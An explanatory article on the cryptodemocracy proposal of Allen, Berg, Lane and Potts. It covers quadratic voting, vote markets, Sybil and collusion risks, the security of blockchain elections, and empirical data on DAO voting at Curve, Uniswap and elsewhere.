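# Cryptodemocracy and the governance of AI in the work of Jason Potts and his colleagues

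## What is a cryptodemocracy, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Cryptodemocracy is a proposal from economics for making collective decisions on a blockchain, the kind of shared digital record that underlies Bitcoin. Voters hold their votes as property rights, which they can use, delegate or exchange. The idea comes from Darcy Allen, Chris Berg, Aaron Lane and Jason Potts, who worked together at RMIT University in Melbourne. It applies to elections for public office and to companies, trade unions and other bodies whose members vote.

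A blockchain is a record that many computers keep under common rules, so that no party can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically. For example, it can hold a buyer's payment and release it once the seller has delivered. A token is a transferable unit on a blockchain, and it may carry voting rights. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts, and its members usually vote with tokens.

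### The authors and their texts

All four authors had posts at RMIT's Blockchain Innovation Hub. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, calls the hub the world's first social science research institute on blockchain. Potts founded and directed the hub. He is now professor of economics at Alfaisal University in Riyadh, and his faculty page there also lists a research affiliation with MIT's Sloan School. Allen was the hub's deputy director from 2022 to 2024 and remains at RMIT as an associate professor, according to his RMIT page.

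Allen, Berg, Lane and Potts wrote a 2017 working paper, *The economics of crypto-democracy*, which credits the name to an earlier conference paper by Sinclair Davidson, De Filippi and Potts. The same four also wrote the journal version, *Cryptodemocracy and its institutional possibilities* (2020). Allen, Berg and Lane wrote the book *Cryptodemocracy* (2019) without Potts. Separately, Berg, Davidson and Potts wrote a 2023 paper on generative AI, and Potts alone wrote a 2025 essay on AI regulation.

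### Democracy as a choice under costs

Allen and colleagues begin by treating democracy as an economic problem. People with different goals have to make decisions together, and transaction and information costs limit how they can do it. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms, and checking and enforcing them. In an election, they include the costs of enrolling voters, verifying their identities, counting the ballots and protecting the count from tampering. A society must also decide who may vote, which matters to put to a vote and which to leave to the market, and how votes turn into decisions, and the technology available at the time limits its options.

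Their main historical example is Athens, which filled several hundred offices a year by lottery, including the seats on its governing Council of 500. Each citizen who wanted to take part owned a bronze identity plate. Officials slotted the plates into a tall marble machine, the kleroterion, and drew them out according to the roll of a die. The order of the draw decided who got which office. The Athenians first introduced the machine to make juries harder to tamper with, and they may have run the procedure twice to stop its operators from cheating. Potts and his colleagues think the machine made Athens more democratic by the city's own standards, because it made an honest lottery easier to run.

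A more familiar example is Britain, where before the Reform Act of 1832 a would-be voter swore an oath at the poll that he was qualified. That worked in a small borough where people knew each other. The Act enlarged the electorate and required an electoral roll, which moved disputes about eligibility away from the poll. In both examples, a way of identifying people made a form of democracy more practical, and Potts and his colleagues expect blockchains to do something similar.

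### The institutional possibility frontier

Potts and his colleagues compare voting systems using a diagram that Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues introduced in *The New Comparative Economics* (2003) to compare capitalist institutions. The diagram is based on two dangers, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the risk that private people take what belongs to others, through theft, broken agreements or monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is the risk that the state or its agents do the taking. A state with more power to prevent private theft also has more power to take property itself.

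Each workable institution is a point on a graph, with a society's losses from dictatorship on the x-axis and its losses from disorder on the y-axis. Both are measured in the same units, relative to a world with perfect property rights. The institutional possibility frontier joins the points at which the society cannot reduce disorder without accepting more dictatorship. It slopes downwards, and Djankov and colleagues assume that it bows towards the origin, so each extra unit of state power removes less disorder than the one before.

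Total loss is x + y, so combinations with the same total lie on a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees. The efficient institution is the point where the lowest such line touches the curve. There, one more unit of loss from dictatorship would reduce the loss from disorder by one unit.

The original application was the control of business. A society that wants honest sellers of shares can rely on their concern for their reputations, let cheated investors sue, appoint a regulator to inspect the books, or have the state take over share issues. State power grows with each step. The position of the whole curve, which Djankov and colleagues call civic capital, also matters. In their example, Sweden can try either laissez-faire or socialism and still get decent results, but property in Albania would remain insecure even if the country balanced the two dangers perfectly.

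Allen and colleagues apply the diagram to elections. Disorder costs include fraudulent registration, impersonation and multiple voting by private individuals, as well as the system's failure to capture some preferences, which shows up in turnout. Dictatorship costs include ballot-stuffing and rigged counts by officials, and mistakes in a state-controlled register. Bribery and violence are disorder costs if a private person is responsible and dictatorship costs if a public official is.

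Official negligence is a dictatorship cost too. At the 2013 Australian federal election, the Australian Electoral Commission lost 1,370 ballot papers in Western Australia, and the High Court ruled the state's Senate election invalid. The commission's independence from the government protects voters from rigging, but not from a mistake by the one body that holds all the ballot papers.

The authors place four arrangements on the curve:

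- At the far right, where dictatorship costs are highest, the ruling party or candidate controls a single electoral authority.
- Next comes a single authority that is independent of the government, such as the Australian commission.
- Further left is a system with several authorities, as in the United States, where each state runs the election of its own federal representatives.
- At the far left, private firms run separate voting systems, as they already do for many public companies and membership organisations.

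Moving left spreads power out and gives people some choice between systems, but it also leaves more of the policing to private effort.

### Why a blockchain might move the curve

Allen and colleagues agree that a central electoral commission could make its roll harder to manipulate by keeping it on a blockchain, but they expect larger gains in decentralised systems, which suffer from fraud, duplicated effort and weak enforcement. The usual remedy is to put someone in charge, but a shared ledger might reduce these problems without doing so. They therefore predict that the curve will shift inward, mostly through lower disorder costs.

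An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the shift is uneven. Suppose the curve is y = 16/x. The total x + y is lowest at x = 4, where each cost is 4 and the total is 8. A technology that removed one unit of disorder from every arrangement would cut the total to 7, but the best arrangement would still be at x = 4. If the technology instead changes the curve to y = 9/x, it removes the most disorder where the state is weakest, and the best point moves to x = 3, with a total of 6. The society does better by decentralising only in the second case. A blockchain could therefore make elections cheaper everywhere without giving a society any reason to change who runs them.

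The working paper proposes that blockchains lower both kinds of cost. The abstract of the later version, the 2020 article, makes a narrower central claim, that blockchains lower disorder costs, mainly by bringing more information about preferences into democratic decisions. This claim depends heavily on the wider definition of disorder. Djankov and colleagues had in mind people who take things from other people, which doesn't cover a failure to count how strongly voters feel. The article's example of a better way to count strong feelings is quadratic voting, which charges people steeply rising prices for extra votes.

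### The book's version

Allen, Berg and Lane redrew the diagram in their book. According to Abigail Devereaux's review for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, the vertical axis now shows decision costs and the horizontal axis agency costs. Decision costs are what it takes for a group to reach a decision. Agency costs are the losses people suffer when someone who decides for them pursues other goals. Athens is on the left, with high decision costs and low agency costs, and the direct election of a president is on the right. The trade-off is an old one in public choice economics, which studies politics with the tools of economics. Alston, Law and colleagues, writing on blockchain networks, cite James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 work for the point that decentralisation raises the cost of making decisions. They weigh this against the benefit of less oppression and corruption.

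The article's diagram compares ways of administering an election, and the lost ballots fit it well, while the book's diagram compares how much decision-making people delegate to others. Two countries that elect a president directly could be close together on the book's curve even if an independent commission counted the votes in one and the ruling party counted them in the other.

Allen, Berg and Lane describe cryptodemocracy as "a base layer of economic and political infrastructure" on which various systems of government can emerge. Once people own their voting rights and can make contracts about them, they can create a representative assembly, a direct vote or a system that does not yet have a name. Devereaux considers this the radical part of their book, because people would choose the rules for making collective decisions as well as the outcomes. The book's worked cases, corporate governance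 and labour unions, are more modest. Because the base layer can support almost any system of government, it is hard to predict which one people will get, or whether the costs of a new kind of system will be low.

### Can anyone check the shift?

The inward shift is a conjecture, because the working paper does not measure either cost, with or without a blockchain. It suggests using experts' perceptions of electoral integrity to study the trade-off and gives historical cases such as the lost ballots. For the benefits of blockchain voting, it relies on the claims of proponents such as FollowMyVote, an online voting venture that promised security, anonymity and fairness.

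The costs would be difficult to measure in any case, because the theory treats them as subjective. In *Subjective Political Economy*, Allen and Berg (2017) argue that dictatorship and disorder cost whatever the person choosing perceives them to cost, and that institutions are therefore chosen by individuals rather than societies. This view has some appeal because it explains why two people can look at the same electoral commission and disagree about whether to trust it. But it also rules out a single curve, because the 45-degree line requires both losses to be in common units, and private perceptions have no obvious common unit. Claiming that the curve shifts inward then means making a claim about how a great many people will feel about a new voting system. For someone who can follow a hand count but cannot read code, the curve might well shift outward.

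The original theory also doesn't guarantee that new technology helps. Djankov and colleagues observe that when production grows in scale and people deal with each other faster, private expropriation gets easier and the curve moves out. A voting technology could have the same effect if it opened new ways to cheat.

### Who validates the blocks?

The most direct objection comes from the legal scholar Yoan Hermstrüwer, whose *Democratic Blockchain Design* (2019) argues that a blockchain's democratic potential depends on its rules for validating blocks, the batches of entries that make up the record. Neither proof-of-work nor proof-of-stake gives each person an equal say in which block comes next. Under proof-of-work, computers compete to make that decision by using processing power. Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* explains that under proof-of-stake,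 the system selects validators according to how much cryptocurrency they have locked up as collateral, part of which they can lose if they cheat.

In a project description, *Blockchain Democracy*, Hermstrüwer notes that power has already accumulated in mining pools, groups of proof-of-work operators who combine their machines. Competitors may also buy tokens to gain voting power. According to a post on the University of Oxford law faculty blog (2025), code and records on a blockchain can change when powerful stakeholders agree. After one theft, a chain split and the fraudulent transactions stayed behind on the abandoned branch. This helped the victims, but an election record that could be changed in the same way would depend on the good behaviour of whoever could organise the split.

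In *The Limits of Blockchain Democracy* (2020), which compares American and German constitutional law, Hermstrüwer also questions whether blockchains can verify voters' identities, keep ballots secret, and show that the system recorded and counted each vote as the voter intended. The working paper concluded that blockchains "may not" offer sufficient safeguards for democratic voting in the near future. The published version changed "may not" to "does not".

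The framework allows a reply. It is comparative, so a flaw in blockchain voting counts against it only if the alternative is better, and the Australian commission lost ballots too. Powerful validators also fit on the axes of the book's diagram as an agency cost, because they are agents who may misuse their position. And people can choose validation rules, just as they choose other constitutional rules. *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* (2022) treats protocols, concentrations of power and collective-choice rules as internal forces that together define a blockchain's governance.

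If the costs depend on the validation rules, as this reply concedes, then at most some blockchains lower disorder costs, and each design needs its own defence. The reply also does not solve the problem of identity. Allen and colleagues list fraudulent registration among the costs that a decentralised ledger would cut without central control, but a ledger can accurately record a vote from someone who had no right to cast it. Athens likewise needed bronze plates to identify its citizens, even though it had the kleroterion to select them by lot.

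## How would votes be priced, delegated and traded?

The working paper's main example of a cryptodemocratic rule is quadratic voting. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100, so v votes cost v² dollars. After the ballot, the voters share the money equally. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proposed the rule to correct a weakness of one person, one vote, which gives the same weight to people who barely care about an issue and people whose lives depend on it. Allen and colleagues repeat Lalley and Weyl's example of gay marriage, which an indifferent majority can block, greatly harming a minority.

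### Why the price is a square

Suppose that winning is worth u dollars to a voter, and that she thinks each vote she buys has a probability p of changing the outcome. Buying v votes brings her an expected benefit of p·u·v and costs v², so she chooses v to maximise

p·u·v − v².

One more vote adds pu to her benefit and about 2v to her cost. She stops buying when the two are equal, at v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

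For example, let p be 0.1 and let five people vote on a measure that would cost three of them $20 each and bring the other two $90 each. Its total benefit would exceed its total cost by $120, but it would fail 3 to 2 under one person, one vote. Under quadratic voting, each opponent buys one vote for $1 and each supporter buys 4.5 votes for $20.25, so the measure passes 9 to 3. The payments total $43.50, and each voter gets $8.70 back. After the payment and refund, each opponent is $12.30 worse off instead of $20.

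Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only a quadratic price makes the side with more at stake in total win for every combination of stakes. If v votes cost v³, people buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes, and strong feelings count for too little. Two supporters with $40 each at stake would lose to three opponents with $20 each, by 2.31 votes to 2.45. If v votes cost v to the power 1.5, votes grow with the square of the stake, and one person with $50 at stake beats three with $20 each. As the price of each extra vote gets closer to constant, the rule approaches what Lalley and Weyl call "dictatorship of the most intense voter".

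The proof assumes that all voters agree on p, which is unlikely with only five people. In the example, no single extra vote would have changed the 9 to 3 result, and a supporter who expected that result would have bought fewer votes. The example only illustrates a result that holds for large electorates. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, worked out what happens when voters know only their own stakes and act strategically. They found that p differs between voters but is nearly the same for almost all of them. When opinion leans one way, the exception can be a rare extremist on the losing side who buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters, and the expected loss generally shrinks at the same rate.

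Lalley and Weyl also cite simulations of smaller groups, in which the loss was rarely more than a few percentage points, and laboratory experiments in which people bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. They still describe political and corporate uses as "far more speculative" and advise against them before further small-scale trials.

### The authors' three reservations

Allen and colleagues have their own reservations. The first is that quadratic voting overlooks persuasion, because it takes people's preferences as they are, while citizens also spend time and money trying to change each other's minds. Potts had helped develop a model of this, "utopia competition", in which everyone keeps a single vote and uses their resources to win others over to their ideals. Its proponents claim that this is also more efficient than one person, one vote alone.

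The second reservation is security, because the system has to keep votes secret while letting outsiders check both the count and the money. In *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, Park and Rivest use a toy election with wax to explain the problem. A voter pays v² in cash, receives a block of wax with mass v, and drops it into one of two opaque containers. Officials melt the wax before they open the containers, so they can weigh the total but can't tell who contributed what. Park and Rivest then look for the same effect in encryption that lets officials add up votes without reading any individual vote.

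The third reservation is transaction costs. One person, one vote may be inefficient in theory, but it is cheap to run because nobody has to sell votes, hold the money or pay refunds. Potts and his colleagues propose running the system on a platform such as Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Citizens would program their preferences in advance, and software would buy the votes and handle the payments. This could plausibly reduce the cost of handling payments, although the working paper doesn't estimate the saving. Quadratic voting also depends on checking that each account belongs to a different person, which a smart contract can't do by itself.

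### One person with nine accounts

If someone splits V votes evenly among n identities, each identity casts V/n votes and pays (V/n)², so the total cost falls from V² to V²/n. A supporter in the example pays $20.25 to cast 4.5 votes from one account, but only $2.25 to cast half a vote from each of nine accounts.

When votes cost less, people are also tempted to buy more of them. Suppose one of the three opponents opens nine accounts and buys one vote through each, for $9 in all. The measure now fails, 11 to 9. If every account gets an equal refund, this person also collects nine of the thirteen shares, or about $35.65, and profits from the fraud.

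Ordinary elections have the same weakness, which is one reason they need electoral rolls. A DAO that gives one vote per token avoids it, because holders gain no votes by splitting their tokens between accounts, but people with more tokens get more votes. Kiayias and Lazos (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain governance, conclude that "one person, one vote" doesn't apply to most current blockchain platforms, if it applies to any.

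Proposals for quadratic voting in DAOs often give √*w* votes to a wallet (an account) holding *w* tokens. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, show that holders can get around this by splitting their tokens among wallets. A holder with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes if they are all in one wallet, but 1,000 votes if they are spread evenly across 100 wallets. Fees reduce this gain but don't remove it. If each wallet costs *c* tokens in fees, an attacker with *a* tokens gets the most votes, *a*/(2√*c*), by leaving *c* tokens in each wallet. With a fee of one token, 10,000 tokens pay for 5,000 wallets with one vote each. Doubling the budget doubles the votes, just as it does under one token, one vote.

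Bennett and colleagues then recalculated the votes on 50 real proposals from five DAOs under different rules. At Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would have needed tokens worth $302.6 million on average to match everyone who voted under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting, about $75,000 would have been enough. This is a worst case, because it assumes that honest holders keep their tokens in one wallet and that no extra voters turn out to stop the attack. But the gap is so large that quadratic voting could easily leave small holders less safe than one token, one vote.

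Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to quadratic voting in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*. They prove that square-root weights spread power more evenly as long as the stakes belong to separate voters. If three people hold 100, 25 and 25 tokens, the largest holder's share of the vote falls from two-thirds to a half. They also write that holders can't gain by splitting their tokens among several identities under one variant, in which holders give their full square-root weight to every proposal they support. This conflicts with the theorem of Bennett and colleagues, which covers any rule based only on wallet balances. Arithmetic supports the theorem, since a holder of 100 tokens can give each proposal 10 votes from one wallet or 20 votes from four wallets of 25 tokens each.

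One remedy is proof of personhood, a credential that a service tries to issue only once to each person. Worldcoin uses biometric scans for this, and BrightID uses people's social connections. Bennett and colleagues point out that people can sell their credentials, so this works only if buying enough of them costs more than the attacker stands to gain. They also suggest requiring approval from a second chamber with one vote per token. That would stop the cheap attack, but it would give large token holders back the power to block proposals they dislike.

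### Friends instead of fake accounts

Even perfect identity checks wouldn't stop nine real people from working together. If a supporter persuades eight friends to cast half a vote each, the group gets its 4.5 votes for $2.25, the same price as with nine fake accounts. Allen and colleagues admit that this problem remains unsolved, and note that Lalley and Weyl acknowledged it without offering a solution. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson called collusion his main worry about the rule.

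Later findings differ on how serious the problem is. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites Weyl's 2017 finding that the rule is "somewhat robust" to certain forms of collusion. Kovalchuk and colleagues review 2024 work by Tamai and Kasahara, who found that the rule resists collusion less well than one token, one vote. The second finding is more relevant to a DAO.

Keeping votes secret helps, because an accomplice can take the money and vote the other way. Park and Rivest show that the amounts people spend have to be secret as well. Suppose the first vote costs one cent and officials publish a list of payments without names. A coercer finds two people who already agree with him and orders each to spend exactly $42.13. He can check the list for two payments of that unusual size. Even if he pays them back in full, he gets about 130 votes for $84.26. A single buyer would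 pay $168.52 for the same number.

### From delegation to ownership

Quadratic voting assumes that people know what they want, but many voters lack the time or knowledge to decide every issue. Liquid democracy responds to this by letting people vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, by issue if they wish, and take it back at any time. The public policy site PolicyEd traces the idea to the 19th century. The computer scientist Bryan Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, notes that the term has no standard definition, and builds towards the "delegative democracy" that he proposed in 2002. He compares voting power to a liquid that people can easily divide and direct, so that a voter could give two-thirds of her vote to one candidate and a third to another. Ford also warns that popular delegates could become "accidental dictators" if a great many people happen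 to choose the same one.

In their book, Allen, Berg and Lane treat votes as property. Devereaux explains in her Independent Institute review that a vote becomes a bundle of rights over separate issues, and the owner can sell those rights or delegate them under a smart contract. The contract can hold a delegate's payment in escrow until the delegate meets the agreed conditions, whereas a disappointed voter in plain liquid democracy can only take the vote back.

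Mina, an invented trade union member, holds separate voting rights on pay, safety and the union's premises. She votes on pay herself. She knows little about safety rules, so she delegates that right to Tom, an electrician, and puts $5 in escrow for him on the condition that he votes for stricter inspections. Tom votes against them. The contract returns her $5, and she revokes the delegation before the next ballot, but she can't undo the vote he cast. The union then proposes to move its office across town. Mina doesn't mind either way, but Priya would face a much longer journey, so Priya pays $15 for Mina's right to vote on the move. The contract transfers the right and the money together, and the sale is final, unlike the delegation to Tom.

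### What a vote price reveals

The book's economic argument is that such sales move votes to the people who care most. Mina's willingness to accept $15 shows that the office move matters little to her, and Priya's offer shows that it matters more to Priya. A yes-or-no vote would not have shown how much either of them cared. The authors also expect bargaining to change what people want, since they think preferences "form and evolve through interactions with others". This partly answers the complaint that quadratic voting ignores persuasion.

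But the book's market would undermine the working paper's price schedule if both applied to the same ballot. A supporter who had already bought 4.5 votes would have to pay $10 for the next one, while an indifferent neighbour could buy a first vote for $1. Both would gain if the neighbour bought that vote and sold it to the supporter for between $1 and $10. A vote market exists to allow such trades, which quadratic voting needs to prevent as collusion.

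A price also reflects how much money people have. If Priya were poor, she might care a great deal about the move and still be unable to offer $15, while a rich member who cared little could outbid her. Devereaux thinks it is unclear whether vote sales would lead to more rule by the rich than the present system, in which the rich can already buy influence through expensive lobbying. She adds that members could prevent this by first voting for rules that limit such behaviour.

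This reply works if the members vote on the limits before anyone can accumulate votes. A cap on purchases would also need a reliable identity check, or a rich member could buy through several accounts. Lalley and Weyl offer another solution in their 2018 paper, where voters spend "voice credits" instead of dollars. Everyone might receive an equal number of credits to use across many decisions, so people who spend more on one issue have fewer left for others. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, a 2019 study by Chandar and Weyl suggests that in highly unequal societies, artificial currency or even one person, one vote may be more efficient than quadratic voting with real money. But artificial credits only help if people can't buy them for cash, and that restriction limits the freedom to trade that the book proposes for voters.

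### The security case against blockchain elections

In *Going from bad to worse* (2021), a broader criticism of online elections, Park, Michael Specter, Neha Narula and Rivest argue that internet and blockchain voting would greatly increase the risk of undetectable failures on a national scale. One of their basic requirements is software independence, meaning that an undetected error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots meet this requirement because people can recount them by hand.

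A blockchain protects a vote only after the vote reaches it. If malware on a voter's phone changes the vote first, the blockchain will preserve the altered vote. Such an attack could be cheap compared with a campaign. In 2012, an unpatched flaw in Android phones cost roughly $60,000 to buy. Park and colleagues assume that turning it into an election attack would cost a hundred times as much, about $6 million. They compare this with the $768 million that one candidate's campaign spent in the 2016 US presidential election.

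They also examine a simple design in which the authorities send each registered voter one coin, which the voter sends to a candidate. Anyone can see how everyone voted. An attacker can flood the network with transactions so that some votes miss the deadline, and the operators of a majority of the computers that maintain the record can collude to censor votes. Voters who lose their private keys, the secret codes that control their coins, lose their votes.

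Real systems have also had serious flaws. Researchers found that attackers could change or block votes in Voatz, a blockchain-based app that West Virginia offered to overseas military voters in 2018. Researchers also broke the system for Moscow's 2019 city council election twice, the second time after a proposed repair.

The article covers only political elections. It excludes votes within blockchain applications and leaves open whether electronic voting might suit bodies such as professional societies, where the stakes are often lower. The book's cases of companies and trade unions therefore need separate assessment, although a contested takeover or a strike ballot could also attract a determined attacker.

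The secret ballot, which the article also requires, conflicts with the sale of votes. It prevents voters from proving how they voted, so a buyer can't tell whether they voted as agreed and has little reason to pay. A smart contract that pays for a particular vote needs proof of how the person voted. Mina's contract with Tom needed it too, because it could withhold his fee only if it could check his vote. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, can hide a vote from strangers. But as Park and colleagues point out, they generally don't stop voters from revealing their own secrets, and they can't stop a buyer from watching someone vote.

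A buyer who purchases the voting right itself, as Priya did from Mina, casts the vote and so needs no proof of how the seller voted. The system could keep Priya's choice secret, but it would have to confirm that the right had been transferred, and that gives a bully the same assurance as an honest buyer. If a manager forced Mina to hand over her vote for $15, the record would look just like her sale to Priya.

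## What have blockchain organisations shown about these ideas?

Members of DAOs already hold votes as property, which they buy, sell, delegate and, at an exchange called Curve, rent out. Davidson, De Filippi and Potts describe this kind of organisation as coordinating people like a market, governing shared resources like a commons and having a constitution like a state. DAOs are therefore the closest thing to a trial of cryptodemocracy. The main difference is that most of them give one vote per token, so members don't start out equal as citizens do.

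### From proposal to execution

Suppose a member of a DAO wants to change the fee that its trading service charges. Han, Lee and Li (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, explain that most DAOs have a two-step process. She first posts the idea on a forum, where other members comment on it in a "temperature check". She then submits a formal proposal, for which she may need a large holding of tokens, such as the 2.5 million that Uniswap requires. DAOs typically count the tokens people hold when the proposal opens, so she can't vote and then send her tokens to a friend to vote with again.

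The vote can take place on or off the blockchain. In an on-chain vote, a smart contract counts the tokens and can change the fee automatically, but voters often pay high transaction charges. Off-chain voting is cheaper and usually happens on Snapshot, a platform that 96% of DAOs use, according to Han and colleagues' review. However, the DAO may not honour the result of an off-chain vote, as Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) point out in *Slaying the Dragon*.

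This process can be fast. In March 2023, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank pushed USDC, a stablecoin (a token meant to hold a fixed price), from a dollar to 87 cents. MakerDAO, which issues its own stablecoin, held about $3.1 billion in USDC. Its risk team proposed emergency limits, and members approved and enacted them within 48 hours. Born, Gati and colleagues describe the episode in *Who to regulate?*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper.

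Born and colleagues also sorted 248 proposals from four DAOs by subject. About 28% set risk limits and 23% decided which assets to accept, but only two proposals fell under "governance parameters". The number of votes on governance is probably higher, because quorum rules and upgrades to governance contracts come under other headings. Even so, members mostly voted on how to run a financial service, whereas Allen, Berg and Lane's book expected people to choose the rules for making collective decisions as well. Han and colleagues also note that a company, Uniswap Labs, led the development of major Uniswap upgrades that the DAO neither proposed nor voted on.

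### Consensus or exchange?

The four researchers who wrote the cryptodemocracy article later worked with Trent MacDonald on a general theory of how blockchain organisations govern themselves. *The exchange theory of web3 governance* (Allen, Berg and colleagues, 2023), published in *Kyklos*, contrasts two views of governance. In the "romantic" view, a community votes to reach a consensus. In the exchange view, which comes from public choice economics, voters who are uncertain about what a decision is worth bargain and trade with one another. The researchers think the exchange view better explains web3, meaning blockchain-based services.

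If a company pays members of a DAO to vote for a proposal, a romantic sees corruption, while someone who holds the exchange view sees a company revealing how much it wants the proposal and compensating the members who support it.

In the article, Allen and colleagues use three cases, Curve, Lido and Metagov, to explore how governance can reveal value when it is pseudonymous (people act under blockchain addresses instead of names), permissionless (anyone can take part without approval) and composable (anyone can build a new program on top of an existing one). They argue that the resulting patchwork of decision-making centres can make the whole system more robust.

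Lido pools people's deposits of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes them with validators. Depositors get a token that they can trade while their ether is staked, and the DAO chooses the validators and sets the fees. Metagov is a research organisation with close links to the authors. Potts and Berg worked with several of its researchers, including Joshua Tan and Ellie Rennie, on *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), a list of unsettled research questions about these organisations.

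Three hand-picked cases can show that people bargain over votes, but it is harder to tell whether the bargaining benefits members. The best data on this come from Curve.

### Curve's market in votes

Curve is an exchange for stablecoins. Users deposit coins in pools so that other people can trade, and Curve rewards the depositors with new CRV tokens. CRV holders vote on how to divide these rewards among the pools.

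To vote, they must first lock their tokens. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, give the formula for voting weight:

w = a · t / t_max,

where *a* is the number of tokens, *t* is how long the holder locks them and t_max is four years. A thousand CRV give 1,000 votes if the holder locks them for four years and 250 if she locks them for one. The purpose is to favour people who will still own the tokens when the consequences of a vote arrive. Beanstalk, a DAO without this protection, lost $182 million in April 2022 when an attacker borrowed a controlling stake and voted to send himself the money.

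The vote on rewards is worth money to outsiders. A company that issues a stablecoin wants a large pool for it on Curve, and more CRV rewards attract more deposits. The company could buy CRV and lock it for years, but other developers have built two cheaper routes on top of Curve:

- Convex locks CRV on behalf of many users and held 45% of all locked CRV in March 2023. People who lock Convex's own token, CVX, for up to 16 weeks decide how Convex votes.
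- Votium lets anyone offer payments to people who vote for a particular pool. The payer doesn't have to lock anything.

Such payments could steer the outcome. If voters care only about the payment, each pool's share of the votes will equal its share of the money. Suppose that 100,000 votes are available, supporters of pool A offer $60,000, supporters of pool B offer $40,000, and the voters for each pool share its money. Voters will switch pools until both pay $1 per vote, with 60,000 votes for A and 40,000 for B.

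The real figures are very close to this. Lloyd and colleagues compared payments with votes in Convex's fortnightly ballots from September 2021 to March 2023, when Votium payments totalled $248 million. The correlation between a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes was 0.88 in the first eight ballots and 0.99 after that. Only one of the 691 later results gave a pool less than 80% of the vote share that its payments would predict. Lloyd and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the payments caused the votes, since some voters had their own money in the pools and payers may have rewarded support they would have received anyway.

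Frax, a stablecoin issuer, was the largest payer. It owned about 0.1% of the votes locked directly at Curve but spent $103.7 million through Votium, 41% of all payments to Convex voters. By February 2023, a vote had cost Frax 5.1 cents through Curve, 2.2 cents through Convex and 1.5 cents through Votium. These figures somewhat overstate Votium's cost advantage, because Frax can sell its locked tokens when the lock ends but cannot recover its payments through Votium.

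Curve clearly supports the exchange view as a description. Votes have prices, entrepreneurs have built businesses around them, and Frax's spending reveals how much it wants the rewards. It is less clear that the votes send rewards to the pools that do Curve the most good. If rewards go to a pool that brings in little business, every CRV holder loses, but a holder who sells her vote keeps the whole payment and bears only a tiny part of that loss. Long locks don't solve this, because her single vote hardly affects the result, however long she has to live with it.

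The payments also appear to bring people only to the paid votes. Of the 9,551 addresses that had locked CRV, 2,555 (27%) voted on rewards. Unpaid votes on proposals to add new pools to the reward system drew an average of 24 addresses.

### How few people decide?

Born and colleagues collected data on four DAOs in late 2022 and May 2023. Aave and MakerDAO are lending services, Uniswap is an exchange, and Ampleforth issues a token whose supply adjusts to its price. The table shows holdings in May 2023 and the share of tokens whose owners had delegated their votes.

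| DAO | Addresses holding tokens | Held by top 5 | Held by top 100 | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 160,973 | 48% | 83% | not available |
| Ampleforth | 26,271 | 59% | 93% | 5.0% |
| MakerDAO | 94,766 | 38% | 84% | 14.8% |
| Uniswap | 369,611 | 46% | 85% | 27.3% |

These figures exaggerate how much power individuals have. Some of the largest addresses belong to exchanges that hold tokens for their customers, and addresses linked to Uniswap itself, which may include its treasury, held 43% of its tokens. Delegated votes are a better guide, and they are concentrated too. At Uniswap, 18 leading voters controlled 52% of them, and at Ampleforth, 20 controlled 96%.

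Born and colleagues tried to identify the leading voters using web searches, forums, social media and transaction records, but could not identify 25 of the 68 in the first period. This is a drawback of the pseudonymity that interests Allen and colleagues. Where no escrow contract holds the delegate's pay, a voter's basic remedy is to take the delegation back, but she may not know when to do so if she can't tell who her delegate works for.

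The broadest evidence comes from Han, Lee and Li's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (*Management Science*), which covers 570 DAOs and their Snapshot votes from July 2020 to September 2024. The three largest voters cast 68% of the votes on average, and at least 48% in three quarters of the weekly observations of each DAO's voting. The median number of voters was 28.

Earlier on-chain data look much the same. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, studied the votes at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap up to the end of 2022. On average, voters used between 3.2% and 7.7% of all tokens in a vote. In most cases, the three or four voters with the most tokens accounted for half the votes cast on a proposal. Lido, one of the *Kyklos* article's cases, had an average of 6.5 voters per proposal.

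Low turnout is consistent with the exchange view, which predicts that people with little at stake will abstain or let someone else decide. Han and colleagues report in their review that participation in DAOs is similar to that of small investors in company votes. But low turnout counts against the claim that cryptodemocracy brings more information about preferences into collective decisions. The original theory uses turnout as a measure of performance, and by that measure a vote in which 95% of tokens go unused performs badly, even if a smart contract counts the other 5% perfectly.

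The largest investor doesn't always win, even when votes are concentrated. In February 2023, Uniswap voted on whether to use a messaging service called Wormhole to expand to another blockchain. The venture capital firm a16z, one of the DAO's most powerful voters, had invested in a rival service and voted against. Several delegates to whom a16z had lent voting power, mostly university clubs, voted in favour, and the proposal passed. Falk and colleagues also estimated that an outsider would usually have needed hundreds of millions of dollars to buy enough tokens to change a result, but Curve's prices show that renting votes can be much cheaper.

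### When is a large holder dangerous?

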